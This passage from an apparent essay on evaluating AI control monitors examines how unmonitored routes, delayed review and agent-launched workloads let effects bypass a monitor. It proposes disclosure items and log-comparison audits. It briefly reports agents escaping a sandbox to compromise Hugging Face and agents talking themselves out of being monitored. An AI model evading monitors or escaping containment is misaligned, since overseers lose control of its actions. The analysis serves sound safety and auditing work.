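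The count is also self-reported, since Son wrote the operating system, the gateway and the program that counted the paths. The results come from a single start-up of one machine, though the code is open source, so others could repeat the count. The program counted only synchronous paths, in which the agent makes a call and waits for it to return, so the count leaves out scheduled jobs and other delayed effects. For the twenty tools, the program requested a verdict from the gateway without running the tool. This confirms that the gateway checks such calls, but not that a refused tool has no effect.

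A mediated path can still let harmful calls through. In Son's own test with 101 proposed calls, the gateway stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and wrongly stopped 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Dangerous calls get through partly by design, because the gateway records a warning but lets a call proceed if its model's confidence that the call is dangerous is between 70 and 90 per cent.

Even so, withdrawing the claim of 123 out of 123 makes the paper more useful, because that claim gave readers nothing to investigate. With the revised count, readers can identify six calls that an operator can disable or put behind another control.

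### What the simplification is good for

Control researchers have sensible reasons to assume that every action passes through the monitor. Most importantly, the assumption isolates the monitor's quality. If every action arrives on time, each miss is an error of judgement, and researchers can compare two monitors on the same proposals. Measuring the monitor and the gaps separately also takes less testing. By the usual statistical standards, experimenters would need about 2,400 harmful attempts in each setup to distinguish a total miss rate of 5 per cent from one of 6.9 per cent, whereas a single harmless test file is enough to show that a route around the monitor is open.

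The monitor that does better in the experiment may do worse in deployment. For example, one monitor might read commands and another the web pages they produce. In a container where nothing keeps running after the call that started it, the first might score slightly higher because it has the agent's whole history. With a file watcher running, the second could reject a half-finished page that the first never receives. A study that assumes that nothing happens after a call ends can't detect this reversal, so its ranking of the monitors holds only for deployments where that assumption is true.

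Runs are also easier to repeat when each starts from the same clean container and executes one command at a time. Researchers can then replay old proposals to a new monitor and attribute any difference in results to the monitor. But repeatability only requires leaving out random disturbances. Experimenters can still make a test realistic with planned ones, such as a script that edits the page template two seconds after each approval or a build scheduled for a fixed moment. Khan's framework tests included parallel actions and cancellations and still gave the same result in every environment.

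A third defence is that operators can make the assumption true by running the deployed agent in the same kind of container the experiment used, ending all its processes after each call, and letting effects out only through a gate such as SoundGate. The experimental figure then applies to whatever passes through the gate. OpenAI follows part of this approach when it trains frontier models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes with few privileges, virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

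Containment, however, limits what an agent can do, and it may fail. The documentation team would lose its live preview, and an agent that administers servers could hardly work at all. OpenAI's employees can give its models access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, so for internal use OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level controls and monitoring. On 20 September 2026, a configuration fault let a model in training gain limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. An operator who relies on containment therefore has to test the container as carefully as the monitor.

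Finally, later review can be enough for effects that operators can undo, such as edits under version control, as long as it happens before anyone acts on the change. In October, OpenAI described replaying the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about half an hour after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than thirty hours before the agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did this reconstruction itself and hasn't published independent validation, but the replay shows how a monitor that only raises an alarm can still do so early enough.

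Half an hour is too long for other effects, such as the documentation build, which publishes sixteen seconds after it starts. Whether an edit can be reversed also depends on the setting. A price list saved at 16:00 is easy to remove before the nightly job publishes it at 23:00, but not if a file watcher publishes it within seconds. An evaluator who relies on later review should therefore state, for each kind of effect, how long the review takes and how soon someone outside could act on the change.

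### What OpenAI has said about coverage

OpenAI has published more about its monitoring coverage since the Hugging Face incident, which began in internal evaluations where its misalignment monitors weren't active. According to its statements, coverage has expanded steadily, but the unit of measurement can change from one statement to the next.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. The new monitoring requirement covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successes on practice tasks. For the more capable Astra, the requirement covered all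 use with tools. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within thirty minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff could not establish within another thirty minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

The training guidelines that OpenAI published in September were narrower, applying only to reinforcement learning and excluding both internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommended live monitoring that catches as many misaligned actions as possible, with an alert that can automatically pause a run. It also advised developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set limits beyond which a run may not proceed. OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational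 north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

In October, OpenAI disclosed several cases in which an agent was monitored but a workload it launched was not, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). Under OpenAI's plans, each type of workload will need its own safety case showing how it is monitored, and software will shut down any workload that doesn't meet the standard. Applying the requirement to workloads is sensible, because monitoring an agent does not necessarily cover what it launches.

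A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the monitoring system in detail. For models at least as capable as Astra, the system covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which a model uses tools. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of the other models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Inexpensive classifiers screen much of the activity first, and anything they flag gets a more thorough review. OpenAI also sends a random 5 per cent of unflagged activity for review to find what the classifiers miss. That sample can help estimate the classifiers' error rate, but only for activity that reaches them.

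In its most recent statement, from 18 November, OpenAI reports broader monitoring, which now covers its frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, including "all internal deployments that use tools". This doesn't contradict METR's lower estimate, which was published earlier and concerned the share of traffic eligible for monitoring. But nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the newer statement. OpenAI also reports that it has fixed the vulnerabilities METR found in its production safeguards, but METR hasn't verified the fixes.

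Even full coverage in this sense would satisfy only the first of the four conditions, since much of the monitoring happens after the action. OpenAI has also built a control that can, within 35 seconds of a command, stop a research workload's model from producing further output. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to write their own off switch. But processes that the model has already started may keep running, and the documentation build could publish twice in 35 seconds.

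### What an evaluation should disclose

A methods section can explain how an experiment worked. If the study also makes a claim about deployment, the evaluator should disclose the following:

1. **The catch rate's basis.** How many harmful attempts there were, how many distinct ideas they represented, whether the rate is per action or per task, and how many harmless actions the monitor stopped at the same setting.
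2. **The routes.** Every way in which the deployed agent can cause an effect, marked as checked beforehand, checked afterwards, in no need of a check, or open. Each exemption needs a reason, and each open route needs a description of what it can reach.
3. **The count's origin.** Who counted the routes, by what method, in which version of the software, and whether the count includes background processes, scheduled jobs and workloads that the agent launches.
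4. **The differences.** Which tools, accounts, network connections, other writers and user settings exist in deployment but not in the experiment, and how much longer the deployed agent runs.
5. **The delays.** How long each later review takes, and how much time passes between a stop command and the last effect.
6. **The kind of claim.** Whether the figure is an average for the observed mix of routes or a limit that holds whichever route the model chooses.

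The second item takes the most work, and a company may not want to publish a list of its unprotected routes. It could give the full list to an outside evaluator and publish the number of unprotected routes and the most serious effect any of them allows. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, but they would learn more than from a percentage.

### Comparing the monitor's log with the effects

A list of routes may be incomplete, so an evaluator also needs a record of what happened. This record must come from a source that neither the agent nor the harness controls, such as the mail server's log, the web server's history or the kernel's record of processes and connections. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing agent transcripts so that nobody can change them later, and the same protection would suit this independent record.

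The evaluator then takes each effect and looks for the submission behind it. Suppose that in one week, the monitor's log contains 40 approvals for publishing pages on the documentation site, each for one publication, and the web server's history contains 43 changes to the site:

| Result of the comparison | Changes | Condition to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Same pages as approved, after the approval, once | 38 | None |
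| An approval exists, but the pages differ from those the monitor read | 1 | Fidelity |
| A repeat of an approved publication | 2 | Fidelity, as to the count |
| Approved, but published after the harness reported a stop | 1 | Finality |
| No submission at all | 1 | Coverage |

The totals differ by only three, but five changes need an explanation. The two repeats might come from a harness that retried after a slow response. The change without a submission might be a colleague's manual correction, which the monitor was never meant to check. To separate such cases from real gaps, the evaluator needs to know which account and process made each change. Looking for approvals that had no effect also helps, because an approved publication that never happened can offset an unapproved one in the totals.

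For sensitive workloads, OpenAI compares an agent's transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. This helps explain activity that has already attracted attention, but an effect with no transcript wouldn't come up in such a review. To measure coverage, an evaluator has to start from the network log and search for the matching transcript.

The independent record may also have gaps. The evaluator can test it by planting harmless effects, such as ten marked pages published through each known route, some a minute after the tool call has returned. If only eight of the ten appear, the evaluator has to repair the record before drawing conclusions from the comparison.

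If the record is sound and all 3,000 randomly chosen effects have a matching submission, probably fewer than 0.1 per cent of effects in that kind of work lack one. This limit covers only the routes the agent used during the test. An unused route leaves no entry in either log, so the evaluator can find it only by examining what the agent's accounts and processes can reach.
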